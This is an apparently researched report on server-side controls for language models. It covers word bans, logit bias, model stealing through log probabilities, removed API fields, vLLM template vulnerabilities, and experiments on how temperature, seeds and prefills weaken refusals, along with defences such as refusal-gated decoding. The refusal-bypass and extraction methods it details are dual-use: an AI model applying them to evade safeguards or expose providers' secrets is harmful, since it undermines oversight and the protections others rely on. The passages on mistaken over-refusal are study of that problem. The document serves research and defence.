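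To fix this, Jon and colleagues trained a model on stems instead of full words. The share of forbidden words that returned in a different form fell from 25% to 17%, which they describe as a partial success. But more words returned in their exact form, and the total share that returned rose from 34% to 39%, so by that measure the ban became weaker. The translations were also slightly worse. This model received its bans as input and could ignore them, unlike a model whose server masks tokens or rewinds.

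The Taboo experiment included those stricter methods. Asked for a description with no restrictions, Google's small Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words and the target word on 34% of the cards. Instructions not to use the words raised this to 91%, masking tokens in advance to 98.5%, and checking each finished word and rewinding to 96%. The remaining failures under masking and rewinding came from the target word, which the game forbids but the software hadn't banned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with its reasoning switched off, used the target word on 3% of cards when it had only instructions and on 17.5% under either kind of ban. Under these bans, about 6% of the descriptions also switched from Italian to another language, where a list of Italian words matches little.

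Candussio and colleagues then asked eight people to guess the target words from the descriptions. They guessed correctly for 38% of the descriptions written under masking or rewinding, compared with 23% of those written under instructions alone. With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the bans removed the listed words almost completely without stopping readers from recognizing the subject.

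How easily a model finds a substitute for a blocked word depends on what it is writing. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, masked a model's first choice at the start of nearly every word, which is far harsher than any ordinary blocklist. Gemma 3 12B still solved 81% of a set of school maths problems by using other words. Models wrote about 1.4 times as much text on these problems, since roundabout wording takes more tokens. On programming tasks, nearly every model scored zero, because Python has no synonym for "return". A word ban that barely affects a story could therefore break a coding assistant.

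### Lists that act on meaning

A control must respond to meaning to block a subject regardless of wording. Candussio and colleagues tried this in Gemma by finding the internal features most active for each forbidden word and steering the model away from them. With steering, 56% of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than with plain instructions, and 45% switched language.

An output classifier can recognize a paraphrase that no string list contains, but it can also misjudge a text. Even models that read whole sentences can put too much weight on one word. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that all eight models it tested refused fewer harmless requests when an innocuous synonym replaced one word.

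## What providers' documents and security advisories record

A caller can undo a token-level control only through fields that the server accepts. Providers list these fields in reference pages and announce changes in changelogs and in migration guides for newer models. Security advisories describe cases where a field let callers do something the server's makers hadn't intended.

These documents show which fields exist and when a provider changed them, but often not why. A company that stops accepting temperature settings might want to make its model safer, keep its design secret or simplify how it runs the model, and outsiders can't tell which unless the company says so. The documents can also be incomplete. OpenAI names only two older models, o3 and o4-mini, as not supporting the "stop" field. But in the forum thread *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*,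 a developer reported that the newer GPT-5.4 also rejected a stop sequence as unsupported.

### How two fields together exposed part of a hidden model

One change was a well-documented response to two 2024 papers, which showed that callers could combine logit bias with returned log probabilities to learn details a provider kept secret about its model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found a very similar method at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

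Both methods rely on how a model produces its logits. The model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. It then multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get one logit per token:

logits = W × hidden state

The length of the list, called the model's hidden dimension, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's early Llama models, for example, have hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. All 32,000 logits therefore depend on a few thousand numbers.

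Suppose the vocabulary contains only " pot", " pan" and " wok", the hidden state is a single number *x*, and the weights are 4, 3 and 1. The logits are then 4x, 3x and x. One text might produce 4, 3 and 1, and another 8, 6 and 2, but the ratio is always 4:3:1. Anyone who sees a few sets of logits can infer that the hidden state is a single number. They can also work out the weights, except for their overall scale, since doubling every weight and halving *x* would give the same logits. The same principle applies to a real model, but it takes thousands of sets of logits.

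OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000, rather than full sets of logits. But a caller could use a logit bias to lift any token into that short list, then subtract the bias to work out the values the API had left out.

Carlini and colleagues first tested their method on six open models with known hidden dimensions. They were exact or off by one for five of them, but got 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the same model's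 hidden dimension at about 4,096 and said their method would cost under $1,000.

The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run GPT-3.5 Turbo with it alone. However, a model's hidden dimension often indicates its total size, which OpenAI had not published. Carlini and colleagues were also concerned that later work might extend the method to recover more.

Researchers who extracted weights from OpenAI's models told every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several others, about their method. They got OpenAI's approval before the extraction, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the method or make it more expensive.

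In March 2024, a developer reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that a bias of +100 no longer seemed to have any effect in OpenAI's API. The developer later concluded that biases still changed what the model wrote, but that since March 3 they had not changed the log probabilities it returned. A caller could still push an unlikely token into the answer but could no longer read its score in the same way. Nobody from OpenAI explains the change in the thread, but it would break the link between biases and log probabilities that the researchers had used. Latitude's test with " Paris" would also come out differently today, because the reported probability would stay the same whatever the bias.

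Separating the two fields doesn't remove the leak completely. Under greedy decoding, a caller can still infer something about the logits from the size of the bias needed to change the answer, but this takes many more requests. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated a cost of $16,384 without log probabilities and $410 for their cheapest method that uses them.

### Auditing a model through the same fields

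Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should consider leaving such fields in place. The pattern in a model's logits depends on its weights, so it can serve as a signature. In tests on open models, they could identify with high accuracy which saved version of a model had produced a given output.

Outsiders could use these signatures to check up on a provider. Suppose a translation agency tests a model before using it for contracts. If the provider later replaces the model unannounced, the agency's tests no longer apply, and a changed signature would reveal the swap. A signature could also show that a company is selling access to somebody else's open model as its own.

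This kind of audit depends on the provider's cooperation. A provider that wants to hide a swap can stop returning log probabilities, although customers would notice the missing field. Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious way to prevent the leak without redesigning the model or making the API much less useful.

Log probabilities can also reveal facts about a model even when the caller applies no logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model uses to calculate its logits. Providers can choose among several formats: FP32 uses 32 bits per number, BF16 and FP16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Formats with fewer bits save memory but round more coarsely.

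Their method looks for traces of this rounding. Imagine a very coarse format that can store only multiples of 0.25, and three tokens with logits of 5, 4.25 and 2.5. To turn logits into log probabilities, the server subtracts the same constant from each one:

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The constant is 5.441 in this example, so the log probabilities are −0.441, −1.191 and −2.941. Adding 5.441 to each turns all three back into multiples of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues search for a constant that makes every value fit a given format. With 20 values, a much coarser format is very unlikely to fit by chance.

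OpenAI returns up to 20 alternatives for each position, so the method needs only one request. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32. The method doesn't need logit bias, so OpenAI's March 2024 change didn't prevent it.

The number format a provider uses is a minor secret, and customers might reasonably want to know if the provider switches to a coarser one. But the result shows how hard it is to predict what people can learn from an API field. OpenAI offered log probabilities for developers' convenience, and researchers kept finding more information in them.

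### Fields that the newest models reject

Providers have since removed several fields altogether. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, accepts no custom values for temperature or top-p and returns no log probabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has removed fields in several steps:

| Model | What a request can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Set temperature and top-p together |
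| Claude Opus 4.6 | Supply a prefill, the beginning of the model's own answer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Force the model to call a tool |

Anthropic's *Release Notes* record the earliest of these restrictions. Claude Opus 5 inherited the restrictions on prefill and sampling, and its migration guide lists both. A tool, in the last row, is a function in the developer's program that the model can call, such as a weather lookup. Anthropic rejects requests that force a tool call on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes the same restriction. According to the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, all three later restrictions apply to that model, so a request fails if it contains a prefill, a sampling setting or a forced tool call.

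Once a provider rejects every value except its own, the setting becomes a server-side control. A caller can't raise the temperature of Claude Opus 5 by editing the request, because the server returns an error. Recent versions of Anthropic's Python library also block the setting. That check runs on the developer's computer, so anyone could bypass it by writing the request by hand, but Anthropic repeats it on its server, as MITRE recommends.

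The error also tells developers at once that the setting is unavailable, whereas Google's backend simply ignores temperature on one recent model.

The restrictions apply to particular models, so a caller may be able to avoid them by choosing an older one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, still accept a prefill. To remove a field for safety reasons, a provider would have to remove it from every model capable of the harm, or retire the old models.

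At OpenAI, a restriction can also depend on another field. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the "reasoning effort" setting controls how much of this they do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from their requests when the effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so these fields are never available for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies that callers of these models can get the fields back by switching reasoning off.

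OpenAI's documents don't make clear whether GPT-6 supports logit bias and stop sequences. The API reference still lists both fields, and its sample request names GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, but it also warns that support varies between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't include either field among the settings to remove, though given the error with GPT-5.4, that omission doesn't prove that "stop" works.

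### Whether safety was the reason

In these guides, both companies present the removals as routine changes that developers must make to their code, and neither gives safety as the reason. OpenAI does cite safety for another feature of GPT-6 Astra, automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which it describes as part of its strengthened safeguards. Anthropic describes its classifiers as a safety measure in the same guide that lists the rejected fields.

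OpenAI's rule about reasoning effort suggests that it removed temperature for technical reasons. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to stop callers from weakening refusals, it probably would not have restored the setting for anyone who turns reasoning off. Its strongest models never accept the setting, and OpenAI might have wanted tighter control over them, but the guide contains no evidence of this.

Secrecy is another possible motive, at least for withholding log probabilities, though again OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason. The method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't work on a model that returns no log probabilities, and such a model is much more expensive to study with logit bias.

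Sampling settings can also interfere with other controls, which gives providers another reason to stop callers from changing them. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that it now watermarks text from several Claude models, with possible exceptions for non-default sampling settings, according to Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of software announcements. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognize machine-written text. Many watermarks slightly change which tokens the server picks, so a caller who changes the sampling settings could disturb the pattern. Anthropic had removed sampling settings from its newer models before this announcement, so the removal may be unrelated to the watermark.

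Removing an API field can improve safety even if the provider did it for another reason. If a high temperature makes a model refuse less often, a fixed temperature prevents that. But a provider that removed a field for convenience might bring it back for the same reason, and developers would have no safety commitment to cite.

### What developers used the fields for

Most developers wanted these fields for ordinary work. The developer who noticed OpenAI's change in March 2024 had been using a bias of +100 to limit the reported log probabilities to a few chosen tokens. This is useful for classification, where a model picks one answer from a fixed set.

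Suppose an online shop sorts customer messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other", and each label is a single token. For one message, the model gives the labels the probabilities in the second column. The remaining 55% goes to tokens that aren't labels, such as the start of a polite sentence.

| Label | Original probability | Probability with +100 on all three labels |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.30 | 0.667 |
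| delivery | 0.10 | 0.222 |
| other | 0.05 | 0.111 |

The equal biases exclude every other token but keep the ratios between the labels' probabilities, so the shop gets an answer from its list and a measure of how probable it is relative to the other labels. The shop could then send uncertain cases to staff.

Since March 2024, the log probabilities would match the second column even with the bias. The shop can still calculate the third column by dividing each number by 0.45, the sum of all three, but only if the API returns all three labels among its alternatives. *Logit_bias does not work now* describes a developer who had this problem because the API returned only the most likely tokens.

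OpenAI now sells a separate service for this kind of task. According to OpenAI, its Decisions API left beta on October 22, 2026, returns answers of a fixed type, and accepts up to 400 questions per request. Developers who only need a label can use it without access to logits. The same approach could work for other uses, since providers can often offer the result developers want without exposing the low-level setting they used to get it.

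Anthropic lists the reasons developers had for using prefill, with a replacement for each:

| What developers used prefill for | What Anthropic suggests instead |
|---|---|
| Fixing the output format | Structured output, or a tool with a fixed list of values |
| Skipping the introduction to an answer | An instruction to answer directly |
| Avoiding unwanted refusals | Clear instructions in the user's message |
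| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes where the answer stopped |
| Reminding the model of earlier context | A reminder in the user's message |

Of the replacements, only structured output gives the developer a comparable guarantee, since the others are requests that a model might not follow. The entry on refusals also suggests a risk, because a field that can prevent a mistaken refusal might prevent a justified one too.

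Developers also can't be certain that Claude Sonnet 5.5 will call a tool. They could previously require Claude to call a weather lookup, for example, before it answered, but with Sonnet 5.5 they can only ask for this in the prompt. They can still require any call to follow the tool's schema.

Anthropic points out that setting the temperature to zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. Many developers set it to zero for that purpose, so some will lose less than they expect without that control.

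Unclear documentation can leave developers unsure which settings a model supports. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer asks whether OpenAI has dropped log probabilities, because requests that used to work now return a general server error. Developers can't tell from such an error whether the provider removed the feature or broke it by accident. Another developer tested four models. GPT-5.1 returned several alternatives per position, but requests for two or more failed on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. These requests later started working on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a developer complains that no official document shows clearly which GPT-5 models accept which settings, and another participant responds with their own table of reasoning settings.

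### Servers that keep the fields

People who run open models on their own machines can avoid all these restrictions. vLLM accepts the usual OpenAI fields and adds many more. They affect nearly every stage of generation:

| What the caller can change | Examples of fields in vLLM |
|---|---|
| How the server draws a token | temperature, top_p, top_k, min_p |
| Which tokens are available or favoured | logit_bias, allowed_token_ids, bad_words |
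| When the answer ends | stop, stop_token_ids, min_tokens, ignore_eos |
| The format of the answer | response_format, structured_outputs |
| How messages become tokens | chat_template, chat_template_kwargs, continue_final_message |
| What the server reports | logprobs, prompt_logprobs, skip_special_tokens |

Some of these fields do more than their hosted counterparts. `ignore_eos` makes the model keep generating after it produces its end token. `continue_final_message` lets the caller write the start of the model's answer, the prefill that Anthropic's newer models reject. `prompt_logprobs` returns log probabilities for the caller's text as well as the answer.

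This openness suits a researcher who is both operator and caller, but it becomes a risk when an operator lets strangers send requests. Two security advisories from 2025 show this risk in chat templates. vLLM's templates are small programs written in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions, so a caller who can send a template can make the server run Jinja code.

The first advisory, CVE-2025-61620 (a CVE number identifies a publicly known software vulnerability), describes how a caller could overload a server with a malicious template. Because templates can contain loops, such a template could use up the server's processor time or memory until the server stopped serving anyone.

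A server that rejected the "chat_template" field would still have been vulnerable, because callers could also choose the template through "chat_template_kwargs". This field carries extra settings for the template, such as whether a model should reason before answering. vLLM combined these settings with its own and let the caller's values override the server's, even for the setting that determined which template to use. This is the same mistake as letting a caller's list of biases replace the server's. The developers fixed the vulnerability in version 0.11.0.

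CVE-2025-62426 concerns the same settings field. vLLM used the caller's values before properly checking them against the template, so certain values could keep the server busy for a long time and delay everyone else's requests. Version 0.11.1 fixed this.

Both advisories concern attacks on a server's availability, not harmful text, and neither reports that anyone used the flaws to get around a refusal. But an operator who puts standing instructions into a template depends on the same code, and a caller who can replace the template can remove those instructions.

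vLLM now has a start-up option, "--trust-request-chat-template", that governs whether the server uses templates from requests. It is off by default, so the server uses the operator's template or the one that comes with the model. An operator who trusts every caller can turn it on.

The project takes a similar approach to custom logits processors, which are code that edits the logits at each step. An operator can use "--logits-processor-pattern" to set a pattern for which processors a request may load by name. If no pattern is set, requests can't load any. This is safer than a list of forbidden processors, because an operator who forgets to configure it gets the strictest setting.

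Other start-up settings are only defaults. For example, an operator can turn off a model's reasoning with "--default-chat-template-kwargs", but a request can turn it back on. Callers can also override a default temperature. But if the operator's generation settings include a maximum number of new tokens, vLLM treats it as a limit for every request, and callers can't raise it. Operators can set the temperature and the token limit in the same file, so they have to read the documentation to learn that callers can override only the temperature.

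## Experiments on sampling settings and refusals

A caller who raises the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, including tokens that start an answer the model's safety training discourages. Experiments on open models show that this weakens refusals, although the models still refuse most of the requests they refused before.

### Why the opening matters so much

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a fake five-star restaurant review, which it would normally decline to write. To keep the arithmetic simple, the first token of the reply has only three candidates, with invented logits.

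| First token | Likely continuation | Logit | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | "I can't write a fake review" | 6 | 97.6% | 82.1% |
| "Sure" | "Sure, here is a review" | 2 | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| "Here" | "Here is your review" | 1 | 0.7% | 6.7% |

Under greedy decoding, the model always starts with "I" and refuses. At a temperature of 2, it starts with a different token 18% of the time. Each later token depends on the text so far, and the most likely text after "Sure, here is" is a review. The model could still refuse, but only if its training prepared it to do so partway through an answer.

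*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how two open chat models answered 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then tested base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% were harmful. For the Gemma base model, the same opening cut the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

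Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model on a set of prepared harmful answers. At each token position, they calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probability distributions for the next token differed. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

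"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that refusals depend on the first few tokens of a response because of how developers train models. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. When developers instead reward or penalize a model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful answer, so there is little for the training to penalize.

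Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Before this training, varying the decoding settings led to harmful answers for 54.9% of the requests in one benchmark and 84.3% in another. After it, the rates were 11.3% and 1.0%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This is good evidence that shallow training caused much of the weakness, at least in this older model.

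*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety training as typical of current models, and tries to make the model decide whether to refuse in a separate assessment step before it answers. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state can still signal harm deep into an answer, even if the text doesn't show it.

### Recognizing a refusal from one step

If the opening matters this much, the probabilities for the first token should indicate whether a refusal is coming. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) tested this in *Do Stop Me Now* as a way to reduce computation, since a server could cut off a stock reply before generating the rest. They recorded the first token's log probabilities in about 3,000 chats and sorted the chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation. Their classifier labeled each chat using the labels of the three chats with the most similar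 log probabilities.

It was right at least 99.4% of the time on five open models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash return log probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, which still gave accuracies of 97.4% and 97.9%, respectively.

However, Kainan and Zychlinski labelled every chat that ended in a harmful request as a refusal, whatever the model wrote. Their figures therefore partly measure how well the first token separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. A smaller test suggests that the signal isn't just a reaction to harmful words. When they told small models not to share a Black Forest cake recipe and then asked for one, the log probabilities moved towards those of the refusals.

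### What higher temperatures did to seven open models

Huang and co-authors found in 2024 that changing only the decoding settings could weaken refusals in the open models of the time. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on newer models and tested a remedy.

The experiments used seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and 2,650 prompts from three public test sets. A model should refuse 1,300 of these prompts and answer the other 1,350. Each model responded to every prompt once with greedy decoding and then ten times at each of three temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal.

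Howard and colleagues took the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding and measured how often it still gave a readable refusal when sampling. The second column of the table gives the average rate over the seven models and three test sets, and the third gives the lowest and highest rates among the models.

| Temperature | Greedy refusals that sampling kept | Refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples |
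|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.8% | 3.2% to 17.2% |
| 1.5 | 95.1% | 5.9% to 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.9% | 14.5% to 38.2% |

At a temperature of 2, a single request usually still gets a refusal, but repeating it raises the chance of a different response, and that chance varies between prompts. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 7B had refused, 6.2% of its samples at this temperature were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt carried the same risk, 47% of prompts would get at least one non-refusal in ten samples. The actual figure, over all the prompts this model had refused, was 25%. The non-refusals were therefore concentrated on some prompts, and many others got ten refusals out of ten.

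Temperature changed the wording of refusals far more than it changed whether the model refused. The next table sorts Qwen2.5 7B's samples on the same harmful prompts.

| Qwen2.5 7B's answer | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

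Stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" became much rarer, but most of the answers that replaced them were still refusals, for example explanations that the request was illegal. The fake-review example makes the danger look greater than it is, because it gives the model only one way to refuse.

High temperatures can also make an answer unreadable. At a temperature of 2 and otherwise default settings, Llama 3.1 8B produced garbled text in 99.97% of its samples. Howard and colleagues could measure its refusals only after changing the rule for discarding unlikely tokens. Their figure for this model therefore shows what can happen when the sampler keeps the text readable, not what a caller would get by changing only the temperature.

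### Checking for a refusal before sampling

The remedy, refusal-gated decoding, lets the server find out whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding before it applies the caller's temperature. It works as follows:

1. The server starts a greedy answer, called a probe, and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after each of the first three tokens.
2. If the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the server throws the probe away and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the requested temperature.
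3. If the text still fits, the server continues the greedy answer and returns it as the refusal. (If it stops fitting later on, the server goes back to sampling.)

The probe for the fake review begins with "I", which could still become "I can't", so the server continues and returns the refusal. The probe for a story about a fox might begin with "Once". No refusal on the list starts that way, so the server starts over and samples the story at a temperature of 2.

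The list combines standard refusal openings with others that Howard and colleagues collected from each model's own answers. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the answers that began with it were refusals. The server discards the probe, so the fox story comes from the same distribution as it would without the gate.

At a temperature of 2, the gate raised the share of refusals under greedy decoding that were kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model.

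For prompts the model doesn't refuse, the probe raised the median response time by only 2.2% to 4.3%, because the server reuses its work on the prompt and the probe adds just one to three tokens on average. Generating a full greedy answer first to check it for a refusal nearly doubled the response time and kept almost exactly the same share of refusals.

A variant of the method often needs no probe because it uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to estimate whether a greedy answer would be a refusal. Given one prompt that the model refuses and one that it doesn't, this estimate ranks the pair correctly more than 99% of the time, so the internal states for the two prompts already differ before the model generates anything. The variant added at most 0.5% to the median response time, although for six of the seven models Howard and colleagues had computed the internal states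 in advance.

### Where the gate falls short

The gate misses refusals with openings that are not on its list. For Qwen2.5 7B, it missed about a fifth of greedy refusals, but ordinary sampling still produced a refusal for most of those prompts, so the gate lost only 4.3% of refusals overall. Many of the missed openings deflected the question or objected to its premise. Howard and colleagues found that only 31 of 8,512 refusals began as if the model were going to comply.

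The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. If a model wrongly declines a harmless question under greedy decoding, the gate returns that refusal every time, while ordinary sampling sometimes produces a useful answer. On prompts that a model should answer, models answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points less often with the gate than with ordinary sampling. The gate also adds no protection if the model complies with a harmful request under greedy decoding.

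Howard and colleagues limited every answer to 128 tokens, so they couldn't see whether a longer answer would have turned harmful. They also switched off reasoning in the models that offer it. A reasoning model writes many tokens before its answer, and sampling could affect the outcome at any of them.

The experiments varied the temperature but not logit biases. If a server applied the caller's biases during the probe, the caller could change the probe's first token too. To prevent this, an operator would have to run the probe on the model's original logits. The operator would also have to keep the gate on for every request, since a caller who could disable it would get ordinary sampling back.

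### Changing only the random seed

A server draws each token using a random number generator, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much the seed affects refusals. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures and producing 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

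The table shows the share of prompts for which the label differed between seeds at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of prompts on average. Many of these changes were between a refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as a refusal, the figure falls to 11.4%.

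The changes were concentrated in certain subjects, much like the lapses in Qwen2.5 7B. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same label. By this measure, 89.3% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Training may give models clearer rules about self-harm than about how much of a song they can quote.

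Larsen agrees with Howard and colleagues that refusals become less consistent as the temperature rises, but he didn't find that models complied more often. The compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. He suggests that some answers had become too incoherent to help with the request.

The studies' results differ partly because they count changes differently. Howard and colleagues' main measure includes only prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, so it can record lost refusals but not new ones. Larsen followed every harmful prompt, including those where sampling turned compliance into a refusal. Howard and colleagues also report refusal rates for all the prompts that a model should refuse. At a temperature of 2, these rates averaged 3 percentage points lower than under greedy decoding, a smaller drop than the 8% loss of greedy refusals suggests. The change ranged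 from a drop of nearly 10 points for Qwen3.8 27B on one test set to a rise of 1.6 points for a small Gemma model on another. These figures count garbled answers as failures to refuse, so they may still overstate the drop.

Larsen's results varied even at a temperature of zero, where greedy decoding involves no random draws. Tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor can still change which token ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Only 17.6% of prompts gave Qwen 2.5 7B exactly the same text with all five seeds. The judge also gave different labels to identical answers for 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar problem, with 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changing between greedy runs. A greedy refusal is therefore a slightly unsteady baseline, and small differences between methods may be noise.

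*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that temperature had a modest effect. In a calibration test that sampled each prompt 100 times at each temperature, the failure rate was 5.5% at a temperature of zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Most of these failures would therefore have remained if the operator had fixed the temperature at zero. The rates don't measure harm alone, because a companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), also counts gibberish as a failure.

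### When a non-refusal is harmless

An answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, one of Howard and colleagues' prompts asks for the GPS coordinates of Wonderland, and a model that replies that Wonderland doesn't exist has neither refused nor caused harm. The judge models called one such answer a refusal, but most of the human annotators disagreed. In a check of 50 answers, the judges matched the human majority on 45 and labeled the other five refusals when the majority did not.

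*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a test that checks only for refusal phrases counts incoherent text as successful help.

Howard and colleagues measured harm mainly on prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples for these prompts were harmful. A high temperature therefore rarely turned a harmless answer into a harmful one, but these figures don't measure how harmful the answers were when a model stopped refusing.

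The only figures on this are for the 31 unusual refusals that began as if the model would comply. Sampling at a temperature of 2 gave 310 samples, of which 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. Even if all the harmful samples were non-refusals, about 70% of the non-refusals were harmless. These prompts are too few and too unusual to give a reliable estimate for lost refusals in general.

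### What this says about closed models

Neither Larsen nor Howard and colleagues tested a closed model. Kainan and Zychlinski did, but they measured the first token's probabilities, not how often a different temperature changes the answer. Their result makes it plausible that refusals in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also depend on how the response begins. It can't show how easily those refusals can be overcome, and it is even weaker evidence of how newer and larger models behave when they reason before answering.

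Several of the newest closed models no longer let callers set the temperature, but the fixed value may not be low. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in Larsen's study, ran at its API's default temperature of 1. The study's four open models were generally least consistent at that setting. If a provider fixes its model's temperature near 1, a caller could still get different answers by resending the same request.

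Outsiders could measure that variation by repeating requests. To find out how much safety the restriction adds, they would also need results at other temperatures, which normally only the provider can produce.

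## Experiments on safety behaviour carried by special tokens, templates and output formats

An ordinary refusal starts with everyday words such as "I can't". Some researchers have instead given refusal its own token, which makes the decision to refuse easier to read and adjust. Depending on the API, callers may be able to adjust it too.

### Which controls share the weakness

A safety control has the same weakness as a logit bias if it works through a token whose probability or position the caller can set. Callers can change a token's probability with biases, masks and temperature, and they can control its position by writing part of the sequence the model reads, for example with a prefill or a custom chat template.

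Suppose a provider trains a model to emit a special token before any story unsuitable for children, and its server withholds stories that start with that token. A caller may be able to get the story without the token by banning the token, or by writing the start of the answer so that the model begins after the place where the token belongs. A separate classifier that reads the finished story avoids both problems. The provider could also keep the special token and stop callers from biasing it or writing the start of an answer, so whether callers can bypass the control depends on the API as well as the control itself.

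### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B on data in which every refusal begins with a refuse token and every other answer begins with a respond token. The model learns to predict one of these tokens first and then write an answer that matches it.

The server emits the refuse token if the token's probability, *p*, is greater than a threshold, *T*. If *p* is 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and answers at a threshold of 0.5. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it, but with a high one it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

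As this example suggests, many of the refusals had little to do with danger. The main test set, CoCoNot, has 1,000 queries that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. The queries to decline fall into five categories, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person with opinions.

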